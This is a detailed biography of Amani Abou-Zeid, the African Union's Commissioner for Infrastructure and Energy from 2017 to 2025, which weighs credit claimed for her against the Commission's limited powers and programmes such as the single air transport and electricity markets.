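# Amani Abou-Zeid: her career from Egyptian engineer to African Union commissioner

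## The office of African Union commissioner and Abou-Zeid's two terms

Amani Abou-Zeid is an Egyptian electrical engineer and development official who was the African Union's Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy from March 2017 to March 2025. She came to the post from the African Development Bank, which lends to African states and projects, and served two four-year terms, the maximum allowed. Her department dealt with transport, energy and digital policy across 55 member states. Official biographies credit her personally with much of what the African Union did in those fields. How much of that credit is plausible depends partly on a commissioner's powers.

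### The Commission and its members

The African Union (AU) is based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, and its member governments keep most of the power. Heads of state and government sit in the Assembly, the highest body. Foreign ministers sit in the Executive Council, which prepares the Assembly's business and takes many decisions itself. Ministers for fields such as transport or energy meet in specialised technical committees, which report to the Executive Council. The AU Commission is the secretariat for these bodies. It is led by a chairperson, a deputy chairperson and commissioners, who each head a department and are responsible for one portfolio of subjects. The Commission had eight commissioners when Abou-Zeid arrived and has had six since 2021.

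Under the AU's founding rules, the Commission can propose measures to the Union's other bodies and carries out their decisions. It also organises the Union's meetings, drafts common African positions for international negotiations, raises money from partners and represents the AU abroad. Each commissioner is responsible for carrying out every decision and programme in their portfolio, and reports to the chairperson.

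Commissioners attend the Executive Council, but only member states can vote there. Each has one vote, and decisions on substance need consensus or a two-thirds majority. The Council, unlike a commissioner, can in principle issue regulations that bind every member state. Commissioners also have no treasury to draw on. The Commission drafts the AU budget, the Assembly has the final say on it, and the money comes from member states' contributions and from donors.

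One decision in Abou-Zeid's field shows how this works. Transport and energy ministers met from 28 to 30 June 2021, and the Executive Council took up their report about seven months later, in the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees*. The Council adopted a road safety plan and technical specifications for an African railway network. It asked the Commission for a feasibility study on producing and trading green hydrogen, among many other tasks for Abou-Zeid's department. It urged member states still outside the AU's single air transport market to join, and all member states to put more money into preparing infrastructure projects, but left both decisions to governments. It also stressed that nothing in the decision should have financial, legal or structural implications for the AU.

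Mohamed Diatta, a researcher at the Institute for Security Studies, made a similar point about the Commission as a whole in an interview with Chakamba (2020) in *Will a new competitive election process for the African Union Commission*. Diatta agreed that the Commission is inefficient in many ways, but blamed member states more than the secretariat for the AU's inaction on peace, security and governance. As an example from economic policy, Diatta said that states were about to start trading under the continental free trade area without having acted on the free movement of people, the single currency or the central bank that were supposed to come with it.

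Commissioners have some independence from the chairperson, who can neither appoint nor dismiss them (Dougueli 2021). The Nigerian economist Adebayo Adedeji criticised this arrangement in a 2007 report. Reformers raised it again in June 2018, but most states refused to turn the chairperson into a "dictator" with the power to hire and fire. Under the founding rules, only the Assembly can remove a commissioner, by a two-thirds majority. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, including their own, but they need governments to nominate them and vote for them.

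### The election of 2017

The AU still used its original procedure for Abou-Zeid's first election. Each of Africa's five regions could nominate two candidates for a portfolio, at least one of them a woman. A panel of ministers, assisted by consultants, then drew up a shortlist for the Executive Council, which voted by secret ballot. A candidate needed two thirds of the votes to win. If three ballots produced no winner, only the top two candidates went on. If three more ballots failed, the weaker of the two withdrew, and the remaining candidate still needed two thirds. If that candidate fell short, the Council suspended the election.

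Rules on region and gender narrowed the field further. The regions that supplied the chairperson and the deputy got one commissioner each, and the other three regions got two each. Every region had to have at least one woman on the Commission.

In January 2017, the Executive Council filled six of the eight seats, recommended all six people for appointment by the Assembly, and left the other two posts for July. Abou-Zeid took Infrastructure and Energy, one of the Northern region's two seats, and the Algerian Smail Chergui took the other, Peace and Security. For Abou-Zeid, the African Union decision on the election gives only her name, gender, country, region and portfolio. It does not include vote totals.

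Her starting date needs a little care, because the announcement of it is muddled. The African Union's *Dr. Amani Abou-Zeid takes the Commissioner reins at the Department of Infrastructure* (2017), a press release of 19 April 2017, opens with the news that she "assumed office today" at a staff retreat. Further down, the same release has her giving her first interview "since taking the helm on 15 March 2017". The March date is the sensible one to use, since the April event was a retreat for a department she already headed. (Staff there discussed, among other things, how bureaucratic steps sometimes outweighed the productive work of the day.)

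The short biography *Amani Abou-Zeid*, on the International Energy Agency's website, gives a third start date, which is wrong. It lists her as commissioner "since January 2016", a year before the Executive Council elected her. It also gives her a longer title, Commissioner for "Infrastructure, Energy, ICT and Tourism", where ICT stands for information and communication technology.

The longer title in the biographies was never the formal one. Some of its wording seems to come from the AU's founding list of portfolios, which gave examples of each portfolio's contents in brackets. For Infrastructure and Energy, these were energy, transport, communications, infrastructure and tourism. ICT fits the list less neatly, because the list put "communications" under Infrastructure and Energy but information technology under the portfolio for human resources, science and technology. In practice, Abou-Zeid's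 department ended up handling digital policy, and it had a division for the "information society" by the time she left.

### From eight commissioners to six

The office changed halfway through her time in it. African leaders had agreed in 2016 to reform the AU's institutions, after a review blamed a complicated structure and limited managerial capacity for poor decisions and a lack of accountability. The Rwandan president, Paul Kagame, led the reform. At a special summit in 2018, the Assembly cut the number of commissioners from eight to six, with effect from the end of the sitting Commission's tenure in 2021 (African Union, *11th AU Extraordinary Summit*, 2018).

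The African Union reduced the number of portfolios by merging political affairs with peace and security, and economic affairs with trade and industry. Infrastructure and Energy remained, under the same name. In February 2020 the Assembly adopted a new structure for the departments under these portfolios, in a decision that called for them to be lean and "performance-oriented" (African Union, 2020).

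The rules for allocating seats also became stricter. The regions of the chairperson and the deputy now get no commissioners, and the other three regions share the six posts, with equal numbers of men and women. Before the reform, the Executive Council elected commissioners and the Assembly appointed them. Under the 2018 decisions the Council does both, although the African Union's general description of the Commission still gives the older arrangement.

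The larger change was that a Panel of Eminent Africans, with one seat for each region, would assess candidates against a job description before ministers voted, with help from an independent African firm. According to Dougueli, the firm was PwC Africa, and the panel that assessed Abou-Zeid had only four of its five members because her region, North Africa, had not named one.

Candidates sat competency interviews and psychometric tests and completed practical exercises. Philomena Apiko, a policy officer at the European Centre for Development Policy Management, told Chakamba that the process cut the field for the six posts from 89 candidates to 25. The AU's legal adviser, Namira Negm, gave the same figures in a statement published in Daily News Egypt's *25 candidates from 18 countries compete in AU Commission elections*. The panel rejected four Egyptians, leaving Abou-Zeid as the only Egyptian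 candidate.

Sitting commissioners could miss the shortlist. Victor Harison of Madagascar, then Commissioner for Economic Affairs, and Albert Muchanga of Zambia, then Commissioner for Trade and Industry, both wanted the enlarged trade portfolio, but only Muchanga scored high enough to be shortlisted. Abou-Zeid's place among the 25 is therefore evidence that outside assessors thought her qualified. It is weaker evidence of what she had achieved in her first term, which interviews and psychometric tests don't fully measure. Governments still made the final choice by vote, and Diatta warned before the election that politics can be "the No.1 factor" in that vote.

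### When tourism left the portfolio

The office kept its name while its responsibilities changed. By 2025, tourism was in the title of another department, the one for economic development and trade. The AU moved it in stages.

Tourism was clearly part of Abou-Zeid's portfolio during her first term. She spoke for the AU at a UN World Tourism Organization conference in Abuja, and *African Union*, a report in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, calls her "Commissioner for Infrastructure and Tourism". The committee of ministers that oversaw her department's work still had tourism in its name when it met in Cairo in April 2019, according to *Zimbabwe leads African Tourism Organization formulation at the AU STC TTIET* (2019), a report in the travel magazine VoyagesAfriq. By the committee's next ordinary session, in June 2021, its name still included transport, infrastructure and energy but not tourism.

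The formal transfer of tourism to the trade department came later. In February 2022 the Executive Council directed the department to add "Tourism" to its name, citing the institutional reform of November 2018, although none of the six portfolios in the AU's summary of that reform has tourism in its name. A year later the Assembly adopted the new name in the African Union's *Decision on Structures* (2023). Tourism most likely left Abou-Zeid's portfolio when the new Commission took over in early 2021, two years before the formal change was complete. An earlier date is possible, because the documents show only that the committee's name changed sometime between April 2019 and June 2021.

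"Tourism" therefore fairly describes part of her job in the first term but is out of date for most or all of the second. Egypt Today (2021) still called her the "Infrastructure, Energy and Tourism Commissioner" when it reported her re-election.

The February 2022 decision also slightly reduced the department's role in energy. The Council told the trade ministers' committee to add oil and gas to its subjects, along with tourism. But in the energy section of the same decision, it asked the Commission and the African Energy Commission, a specialised AU body, to find money for programmes that included the expansion of oil and gas markets. Some overlap between the two departments seems to have been built into the decision. Until the end of her tenure, Abou-Zeid kept a department of three divisions (energy, information society, and transport and mobility), plus a unit to coordinate the AU's list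 of priority cross-border infrastructure projects.

### Re-election and the 50 votes

The Executive Council re-elected Abou-Zeid on 6 February 2021, according to the African Union's *Moussa Faki Re-elected as Chairperson & Dr Monique Nsanzabaganwa Elected* (2021). The formal text, the African Union's *Decision on the Election and Appointment of Six (6) Commissioners*, again gives her portfolio as "Infrastructure and Energy", for a term of four years. The Council filled only four of the six posts that day. Three went to incumbents: Abou-Zeid, Muchanga, and Josefa Sacko of Angola, who had the agriculture portfolio. The fourth went to the Nigerian diplomat Bankole Adeoye, who took the merged portfolio for political affairs, peace and security.

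The Council then postponed filling the health and education posts until the middle of the year. Under the new seat rules, it restricted them to men from the north and women from the west, because Abou-Zeid had taken the north's seat for a woman and Adeoye the west's seat for a man.

In a statement quoted by Egypt Today, Abou-Zeid thanked President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi and the Egyptian foreign ministry for their support and said she had won "with 50 votes, the highest vote rate in the African Union's elections". The business newsletter Enterprise also reported 50 votes, out of 55 member states, citing a statement by CIB, an Egyptian bank on whose board she sat. Both figures therefore come from Abou-Zeid or an institution connected to her, though they may still be correct. Fifty votes would be a very comfortable win, since two thirds of 55 is 37.

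Abou-Zeid won re-election with a reported 50 votes, but nothing official supports the claim that this was a record, because neither the AU's decision nor its press release gives totals. The one published comparison contradicts the claim. Dougueli reported that Adeoye won unanimously in the same election, with 55 votes, and if that figure is right, Abou-Zeid's total was not even the highest that day. There is some reason to doubt the 55, since it requires every member state to have been present and eligible to vote, and sanctions often exclude a few (in February 2025 only 49 states could vote).

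Abou-Zeid's victory shows that she had broad support among governments, after a campaign backed by the Egyptian government. Egypt's National Council for Women called it proof of her success in development projects, which a vote among foreign ministers can't establish.

### Succession and later positions

Commissioners can serve only two terms, so Abou-Zeid could not stand again in 2025. Another Egyptian could not have succeeded her either, because a region that supplies the deputy chairperson gets no commissioners. North Africa was contesting the deputy's post that year, with candidates from Algeria, Egypt, Libya and Morocco.

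On 12 February 2025 the Executive Council elected Lerato Mataboge of South Africa, a deputy director-general in her country's trade department, to the infrastructure and energy post (African Union, *H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, H.E. Ambassador Selma Malika Haddadi, and 4 Commissioners*, 2025). Mataboge took the oath on 13 March 2025, two days short of eight years after Abou-Zeid started. In its statement on the ceremony, published on allAfrica as *Her Excellency Lerato Dorothy Mataboge Takes Oath As African Union Commissioner* (2025), the AU dates Abou-Zeid's service to 2017–2025 and includes the single air transport market and the African Single Electricity Market among the milestones of those years. The AU credits these to itself "during her predecessor's tenure", a more careful wording than many biographies use.

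Abou-Zeid became a trustee of the FIA Foundation on 16 December 2021, ten months into her second term as AU commissioner. The foundation is the independent charitable arm of the FIA, which governs world motorsport. The date appears in both the British charity register (Charity Commission, *Trustees FIA FOUNDATION*) and the British company register (Companies House, *Amani ABOU-ZEID*). The company register still lists her AU post as her occupation. The charity register lists her alongside trustees who joined in December 2025, so she remained on the board for at least nine months after her AU term ended.

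## Education and work before 2017

*H.E. Dr Amani Abou-Zeid*, published by the FIA Foundation, whose board Abou-Zeid joined in 2021, gives the fullest list of her degrees and earlier employers. It lists five of each, without dates. Other documents supply a few dates, mainly for her doctorate and her last years at the African Development Bank (AfDB), but leave most of the 1990s and 2000s unaccounted for.

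### Degrees

Abou-Zeid has a BSc in electrical engineering from Cairo University. The Broadband Commission, an international body that promotes internet access, calls her a telecommunications engineer in its profile *H.E. Dr. Amani Abou-Zeid*, which may be her specialism within that degree. She also has an MBA in project management from Université Senghor, a French-language university in Alexandria that trains people for development work in Africa, and a master's in public administration from Harvard's Kennedy School.

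Sources describe her arts qualification from the Sorbonne differently. The FIA Foundation lists it as a "DES", which normally stands for *diplôme d'études supérieures*, an advanced diploma. A World Bank speaker profile lists it as a BA, and the Broadband Commission calls it a degree. None of them gives a year or a subject within the arts.

The doctorate is the best documented of her five degrees. The University of Manchester's *Dr Amani Abou-Zeid awarded honorary doctorate* (2022) includes the citation that David Hulme, a Manchester professor, gave when the university made her an honorary Doctor of Social Science. Hulme dated her PhD in socio-economic development to 2001. The dates given elsewhere online, 1981 for the PhD and 2001 for the honorary doctorate, are wrong. Hulme also said she took the Harvard degree while writing up her thesis, so she must have been studying there shortly before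 2001.

Her research was a socio-economic analysis of poverty-reduction programmes, but Hulme didn't specify which programmes or which country. A citation for an honorary degree is a speech of praise, and she also chaired an advisory board on research into African cities at the university that gave this one. Those are reasons for caution about the citation's praise, but its dates for the university's own degrees should be reliable.

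### From poverty programmes to infrastructure

Hulme said Abou-Zeid's career began with poverty reduction and later "broadened into infrastructure and energy programmes". The Broadband Commission describes no such shift. It credits her with more than 30 years in leadership roles at organisations such as the AfDB, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), "with a focus on infrastructure and energy programmes". Hulme's account fits better with her thesis and her first identifiable employer.

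That employer, which the FIA Foundation calls only "the Social Fund", is almost certainly Egypt's Social Fund for Development. Egypt set it up in 1991 to channel aid to people whom the government's market reforms were likely to hurt, according to *SFD* (1996), a report in the Middle East business magazine MEED. Donors worried at first that the fund would be too centralised and bureaucratic, but by 1996 they thought it had been very effective at reaching people in need. Her thesis analysed poverty-reduction programmes of this kind, and she may have drawn on her work at the fund, but no document connects the two.

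The biographies give no job titles, duty stations or years for her work with the Social Fund, USAID and UNDP. They also differ on the length of her career. The Broadband Commission's profile, written when she was newly elected, implies that she held leadership roles by about 1987. Hulme's "30 years", counted back from 2022, gives about 1992. The FIA Foundation now credits her with "35+ years in leadership positions", which means 1990 or earlier if counted back from 2025, when she left the AU. Even 1992 is nine years before she finished her doctorate, so she probably spent some of those years in more junior jobs or in study.

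None of these biographies lists the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the UN's regional economic body in Addis Ababa, among her employers.

The African Union's archive may hold a fuller CV with dates for her posts. A likely source is *Candidates for the Election of Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy* (2021), a 46-page file that the Executive Council had before it when she stood for re-election.

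### The bank's representative in Morocco

Abou-Zeid's years at the African Development Bank are easier to check because the bank names the responsible staff in its project documents. The bank's *Integrated Wind/Hydro and Rural Electrification Programme* (2012), an appraisal report from May, lists her on its opening page as resident representative in the Morocco office, but it is unclear when she started. She still held the post in the summer of 2013, when King Mohammed VI decorated her. Her successor, Yacine Fal, took over on 1 January 2014, according to the OCP Policy Center's *Yacine DIAMA FAL, Representative African Development Bank, Morocco* (2014).

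An AfDB resident representative heads the bank's office in a country, serves as its main contact with the government, and oversees its current loans and grants there. The bank opened its Morocco office in 2006 to have staff in the country and to support policy discussions, technical assistance and training. AFIS's *Achraf TARSIM*, a profile of a later representative in Morocco, describes the job as leading the bank's programmes and projects there.

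A representative doesn't decide alone what the bank lends, however. According to the appraisal report, two team leaders from the bank's energy and climate department, Ibrahima Konaté and Youssef Arfaoui, prepared the programme with a team of specialists, one of them from the Morocco office. The report lists Abou-Zeid separately, among the managers and directors. The bank's management then recommended the loan to the board of directors, which had to approve it. Morocco's national electricity authority was the borrower and was responsible for carrying out the work.

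This arrangement helps explain the Broadband Commission's claim that she managed the AfDB's "largest operations portfolio", which probably refers to Morocco. The country was the bank's biggest client in 2012, when it borrowed the equivalent of $1.1 billion, twice as much as the year before and 17% of the bank's total (L'Economiste's *Special Banque Africaine de Developpement N°2* (2013)). The claim is plausible, although these figures cover one year's new loans and a portfolio builds up over many years.

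It is weaker evidence of her own achievement. L'Economiste attributed the increase to Morocco's budget difficulties. Morocco's share also grew because other North African countries, which had borrowed heavily in 2011 after the Arab Spring uprisings, were borrowing less.

For Throne Day 2013, the king of Morocco made Abou-Zeid an officer of the Wissam Alaouite, an order that Morocco gives to foreign ministers, diplomats and others for eminent services to the kingdom (Financial Afrik's *Marocco-AFDB* (2013)). The report doesn't link the award to a particular project.

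Most of her other honours are listed without dates. The FIA Foundation lists Senegal's Ordre du Lion, several appearances in rankings of Africa's most influential women, and a special award for her road safety work at a global ministerial summit. Hulme and the Broadband Commission both say that the European Union recognised her as a "World Young Leader".

### "The world's largest solar power plant"

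*Dr Amani Abou-Zeid* (2021), a conference profile from the Berlin Energy Transition Dialogue, lists "implementing the world's largest solar power plant" among the programmes she carried out at the AfDB and elsewhere. This must be Noor Ouarzazate, a solar complex near the town of Ouarzazate in southern Morocco.

Most of Noor uses concentrated solar power, in which mirrors focus sunlight to produce heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. The first plant, Noor I, has a capacity of 160 megawatts and uses long curved mirrors. It stores enough heat in molten salt to run at full power for three hours without sun. Noor II is a 200-megawatt plant of the same type. Noor III, a 150-megawatt plant, uses mirrors that focus sunlight on a tower. Photovoltaic panels, which turn light directly into electricity, bring the planned total to 580 megawatts.

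The record applied only to concentrated solar power, which the biography does not specify, and to the complex as a whole. KHL's *AfDB funds Morocco energy projects* (2012), a construction-press report, reported that the site was expected to be the largest plant of that kind once it reached its full size, then planned at 500 megawatts.

Morocco built Noor I as a public-private partnership between its solar agency, MASEN, and a consortium led by the Saudi company ACWA Power. Several public lenders helped to pay for it:

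- The World Bank (2011) approved $297 million in loans in November 2011.
- The AfDB's board approved €168 million in May 2012, along with $100 million from the Clean Technology Fund, an international fund that lends on easy terms through development banks (IISD (2012)).
- The European Investment Bank signed a loan of €77.5 million in November 2012 (EIB's *Centrale Solaire de Ouarzazate* (2011)).

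The AfDB's share of the investment in Noor I is hard to calculate. In a text republished as DevelopmentAid's *African Development Bank and Moroccan agency Masen join forces*, the bank called itself the project's leading financial contributor, with nearly 30% of the total investment cost. But *AfDB Is Financing a Real Sector in Morocco* (2014) puts the bank's own contribution at €100 million, rather than the €168 million its board had approved, plus the same $100 million from the fund. The reason for the difference is unclear.

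The lower figure plus the fund's money (about €80 million at KHL's exchange rate) comes to €180 million. That is 27% of the European Investment Bank's cost estimate of €676 million, close to the AfDB's claim, but only 17% of the €1.04 billion that KHL reported. The claim to be the foremost contributor also depends on which figure is used. The package approved in 2012 was worth slightly more than the World Bank's $297 million, but only about $225 million by the lower figure. On any of these numbers, most of the money came from other sources.

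The AfDB had a smaller role in the next two plants. It lent €100 million of its own money for Noor II and III, which together cost about $2 billion, and raised half of a $238 million contribution from the Clean Technology Fund. The German development bank KfW lent €654 million (World Bank, *Morocco*, 2017).

Abou-Zeid can only have been involved in the project's early stages. She was the bank's representative when Morocco officially launched Noor I on 10 May 2013, and very probably when the AfDB's board approved its loan a year earlier. Someone in her position would have dealt with the Moroccan government over the loan and followed the project for the bank, which could have mattered a good deal. But Fal had the job for most of the construction. Fal and the bank's task manager for the project, Adama Moussa, accompanied an AfDB vice-president to the site in October 2014, when more than 1,700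 people were working there. Noor I began operating in February 2016, more than two years after Abou-Zeid had left the post. The AfDB approved its loans for Noor II and III in December 2014, also after she had left (IISD (2014)).

Abou-Zeid did not lead the African Development Bank's project team for Noor I either. The bank's *Summary of the Environmental and Social Impact Assessment* (2011) lists Konaté as team leader and Moussa among the members. Abou-Zeid isn't on the list, but this is weak evidence that she wasn't involved, since the list has no line for a resident representative and she may not yet have started in Morocco.

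MASEN and the consortium built the plant, and the AfDB helped to finance it, so "implementing" is the wrong word. It would be fairer to say that she headed the bank's Morocco office in the early phase of its support for Noor I.

The biographies leave out the wind, hydropower and rural electrification programme, although her name is on the opening page of the project document. The AfDB was to contribute €359 million of its own money, more than twice what its board approved for Noor I. The plans included 750 megawatts of wind power and electricity for 86,000 rural households, about 516,000 people. The programme is the clearest link between her early work on poverty and her later work on infrastructure, but the same caution about crediting her applies.

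### The African Natural Resources Centre

It is unclear what Abou-Zeid did between the end of 2013 and mid-2016. Hulme credited her with helping the AfDB raise concessional finance, which it can lend to low-income African countries on very easy terms. She may have done that work in these years, but Hulme didn't say when it took place.

Immediately before joining the AU, Abou-Zeid was director of the African Natural Resources Centre, according to the World Bank speaker profile. The centre is part of the AfDB but doesn't lend. It carries out research and policy analysis and trains officials to help governments better manage resources such as oil, minerals, water and forests (Boston University's *Ochieng Named Director of African Natural Resources Centre*). In July 2016, for example, it was involved in a workshop on negotiating natural resource contracts.

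Sheila Khama was the centre's director in January 2016, when Stewart (2016) interviewed her for *Development bank seeks to grow North African presence*, and she still had the title in an AfDB release of 22 July 2016, listed by allAfrica (2016). Abou-Zeid took up her AU post on 15 March 2017, so she was director for less than eight months. Hulme's citation places Abou-Zeid's work with Morocco "alongside" the directorship, but the Morocco post had ended at least two and a half years earlier.

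She held the post for only part of a year, which also limits what it can show about her experience. The unit she ran was advisory and managed no loans of its own. Invest-Gate's *Amani Abou-Zeid Named AU Infrastructure and Energy Commissioner*, a business news report of her election, greatly exaggerated her role by calling her "Director of the African Development Bank". Akinwumi Adesina, its president, headed the bank at the time.

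## Transport and energy programmes during her terms

Most of the programmes that biographies credit to Abou-Zeid were already under way when she took office in March 2017. The AU had set up its geothermal grant fund in 2012, and its plans for a single air market and a continental electricity market both go back to 2015. The main additions during her terms were launches, adopted plans and signatures. When the AU launches a scheme, it declares that the scheme exists. Airlines still need national laws and money from governments and lenders, which a commissioner does not control, before they can sell tickets, as do power stations before they can sell electricity across borders.

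### The Single African Air Transport Market

An airline needs a foreign government's permission to carry passengers to and from that country. Two governments normally settle the terms in a bilateral air services agreement, which can limit the airlines, the routes and the number of flights. Restrictive agreements are one reason people travelling between two African countries sometimes have to change planes in Europe or the Gulf.

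In 1999, African ministers meeting in the Ivorian city of Yamoussoukro agreed to remove these limits. The Yamoussoukro Decision became binding in 2002, but governments were slow to apply it. In January 2015 the Assembly tried again, with a plan to create a Single African Air Transport Market (SAATM) by 2017. Eleven states immediately made a "solemn commitment" to carry out the 1999 decision. That June, Abou-Zeid's predecessor, Elham Ibrahim, was promoting the market and urging more states to join, according to SAnews' *Africa ready for a single airline market* (2015).

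The African Union's Assembly created the Single African Air Transport Market (SAATM) on 29 January 2018, ten months into Abou-Zeid's first term, with 23 member states. In its *Decision on the Establishment of a Single African Air Transport Market*, the Assembly told members to abolish any terms in their bilateral agreements that conflicted with the 1999 decision. Eligible airlines were to fly "on the basis of their own economic considerations", subject to safety and security. The Assembly asked the Commission to recruit more states, help members apply the rules and report back within a year. The 2018 decision also records a reservation by Egypt, Abou-Zeid's country and one of the 23, but does not state what Egypt objected to.

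Airlines' rights to fly internationally are called freedoms of the air, and each has a number. The third and fourth freedoms let an airline carry passengers from its home country to another country and back. The fifth lets it carry passengers between two foreign countries on a flight that starts or ends at home. *Liberalisation of the African Skies*, a position paper from the African Airlines Association (AFRAA), lists these among the rights that full liberalisation would open, with no cap on the number of airlines or flights. Cargo airlines could also fly between two foreign countries without stopping in their own.

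A Kenya Airways route shows how the fifth freedom works. In December 2022 the airline planned to start flying twice a week from Nairobi to Dakar, in Senegal, with a stop in Accra, in Ghana. It needed only third-freedom rights to carry passengers from Nairobi to Accra, because it was flying them out of its home country. Passengers who boarded in Accra for Dakar would be travelling between two foreign countries, so the airline needed fifth-freedom rights to carry them. Without those rights the plane could still have stopped in Accra, but the airline couldn't have sold seats for the Accra–Dakar leg alone.

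The EastAfrican's *Kenya Airways targets corporate travel in new Ghana-Senegal flights* (2022) called Kenya Airways' Accra-Dakar service the first sign that governments were serious about SAATM. Kenya and Ghana were among 15 states that had just joined a pilot scheme to test the market. But the airline had flown the same route until August 2014 (AeroRoutes, *Kenya Airways Resumes Accra*, 2022), more than three years before SAATM existed. Governments can grant fifth-freedom rights without SAATM, through bilateral agreements. SAATM is supposed to make those agreements unnecessary by giving every eligible airline the same rights in all member states.

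In a statement a week before the launch, Abou-Zeid said the Commission had played "a key coordinating role" under its chairperson, Moussa Faki Mahamat (African Union, 2018). She predicted that SAATM would create 300,000 additional direct jobs and two million indirect ones. In 2015, Ibrahim had spoken of up to 155,000 jobs from opening the market among 12 countries. These are all forecasts, and it is unclear how many jobs SAATM has created.

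Her department's most concrete contribution after the launch was finding money for the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC), the AU agency responsible for running the market. Soon after her re-election, Abou-Zeid told Aviation & Allied Business (*AUC leading Africa's aviation change amidst crises*) that the AU Commission had applied for funding to the African Development Bank, her former employer. The bank's board approved the request in February 2020, and the bank was to cover roughly 90% of the project's cost of about $7.65 million. In the interview, she also described a joint action plan with airlines, airports and lenders, and a study of what each member state stood to gain.

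Membership grew quickly at first, with twelve more states joining by the time of that interview. Abou-Zeid hoped the remaining 20 would sign by 2022, but only three had signed by July 2025, when AFCAC's *Air Transport Liberalization* gave the total as 38.

After signing, a government must still deposit a formal instrument of accession, revise its bilateral agreements, name eligible airlines and lift its limits on flights before the country's skies are open. Counts of the states that apply SAATM differ because they measure different steps. AFCAC's *African Aviation Transformed* (2026) describes 26 states as "unconditionally opening their skies", but this is the number that had signed a memorandum of implementation. AFRAA counted only eight that had put the required measures into practice as of 2025.

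*One African Sky* (Dean, 2026), a report from an aviation convention in Lomé, Togo, lists 12 of the 38 signatories as having aligned their rules and opened access in practice. Another 16 had done part of the work but still had restrictions, and 10 had signed without any demonstrable change. By that count, fewer than a quarter of the AU's 55 members fully applied the market's rules more than eight years after its launch.

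Air links within Africa have improved somewhat. AFCAC counted 108 new routes between September 2022 and April 2025, 19 of them using the fifth freedom. By June 2026 it had counted 124, including 22 fifth-freedom routes. The fifth-freedom share of capacity rose from 14.5% in 2018 to about 23%. SAATM probably explains only part of the improvement, because the route count began while airlines were still recovering from the pandemic and most of the new routes don't use the fifth freedom. Within four months in 2026, AFCAC moved its target date for a 30% share from 2027 to 2028.

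Airlines mostly blame governments for the delay. Maureen Kahonge, AFRAA's commercial director, told The New Times in *What will it take for Africa to achieve open skies* that some states that had signed SAATM were still denying airlines traffic rights. The aviation expert Derek Nseko said in the same article that governments were protecting state-supported national airlines that couldn't always survive competition. Foster, the chief executive of the South African airline Airlink, called SAATM "more of a dud than a silver bullet" in Travel News' *SAATM beyond rescue says Foster*.

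In 2021, when the interviewer asked Abou-Zeid about the slow implementation, she replied that AFCAC was urging airlines to test the market by using their rights and would help if they ran into trouble. Kahonge's complaint suggests that some airlines tried and that governments refused them. A formal mechanism for settling such disputes was not in place until June 2025, three months after Abou-Zeid left office.

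The AU has since made SAATM part of its official theme for 2027, and Abou-Zeid's successor, Lerato Mataboge, has asked for a list of aviation projects that investors could finance. In Lomé, African ministers also reaffirmed their commitment to the market, but their declaration does not specify how AFCAC will make states comply, according to ch-aviation's *African ministers adopt declaration to accelerate open skies*. Speakers at an aviation summit in Nairobi were still calling for faster implementation that September (Xinhua's *Africa aviation summit calls for deeper cooperation to enhance air connectivity* (2026)).

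### Road safety

In road safety, too, the AU writes plans that national governments have to enforce, since they control speed limits, vehicle inspections and policing. The AU adopted a road safety charter in January 2016, before Abou-Zeid took office, and the continental plan followed in February 2022, during her second term. The FIA Foundation lists a special award for her road safety work, which shows that people in the field valued it but is not evidence that it reduced deaths.

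### The African Single Electricity Market

Grids have to balance supply and demand at every moment, and storing electricity on a large scale is expensive. A country with spare hydropower can therefore sell it abroad only if power lines connect it to a buyer. The two sides also have to agree on a price, technical standards, and what any country in between may charge for carrying the power. Africa has five regional power pools, in which neighbouring countries link their grids and trade under common rules. The African Single Electricity Market (AfSEM) is a plan to connect the pools, so that a shortage in one region could draw on a surplus in another. The African Energy Commission's project page, *African Single Electricity Market*, describes the method as harmonising regulations and combining plans for power stations and grids.

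Work on the African Single Electricity Market (AfSEM) began in 2015 as an EU-supported programme to harmonise electricity regulation. Energy ministers set out the vision of a continent-wide grid in 2018, and heads of state adopted a policy paper, a roadmap and a governing structure in February 2021. According to the African Union (2021), EU-funded experts prepared these documents and Abou-Zeid's department coordinated them. She therefore has a stronger claim to credit for AfSEM than for the Single African Air Transport Market, whose main rules dated from 1999, although outside experts did most of the drafting for AfSEM.

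The AU launched AfSEM by video conference on 3 June 2021. Monique Nsanzabaganwa, the deputy chairperson, formally opened it on behalf of Faki, and Abou-Zeid spoke as the responsible commissioner. She said that "a challenging work lies ahead of us" and asked for strategic, technical and financial support. The market was still only a plan, although the headline of the AU's press release announced the launch of the "World's Largest Single Electricity Market". The AU expected the first phase to be complete by 2023 and the whole market to be operating by 2040.

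The 2040 date applies to the market. The UN's development goals set an earlier deadline, 2030, for universal access to electricity, which Abou-Zeid said AfSEM would help Africa meet. An estimated 600 million Africans have no electricity, and AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, considers universal access by then unlikely on current trends. A continental market could make power cheaper and more reliable, but it wouldn't by itself connect a village that has no local grid.

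In 2019, energy ministers asked AUDA-NEPAD to draw up a master plan for the continent's power systems, a task that took about four years. AUDA-NEPAD estimates that Africa needs to raise its generating capacity from 266 gigawatts to about 1,218 gigawatts by 2040, at a cost of $1.29 trillion. The AU has also produced a ten-year investment plan for cross-border power lines. The World Economic Forum's *How grid integration can power Africa’s future* (2025) presents this investment plan as the way to carry out the master plan.

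The AU took longer than planned to set up the market's institutions. It formed a technical committee to steer AfSEM only at a meeting in mid-2025, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *CMP in focus*, two years after the first phase was due and a few months after Abou-Zeid had left. At that meeting, Kamugisha Kazaura, the AU Commission's director of infrastructure and energy, said that the institutional and operational foundation for the market was in place (Xinhua's *African Single Electricity Market program gains momentum* (2025)). Most of the physical work is still to come. Abel Didier Tella, who heads the association of African power utilities, expects work on connecting the pools to begin between 2030 and 2040, as e-mc2.gr's *African power utilities united on Africa Single Electricity Market vision* reported.

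### The second phase of PIDA

Cross-border infrastructure is hard to plan one country at a time. A landlocked country gets little use from a port road that stops at the border, and neither government may want to pay for the part that mainly helps the other. Through the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa (PIDA), the AU tries to agree on which projects should come first. It adopted its first list in 2012, five years before Abou-Zeid took office. PIDA gives listed projects political backing but does not fund them.

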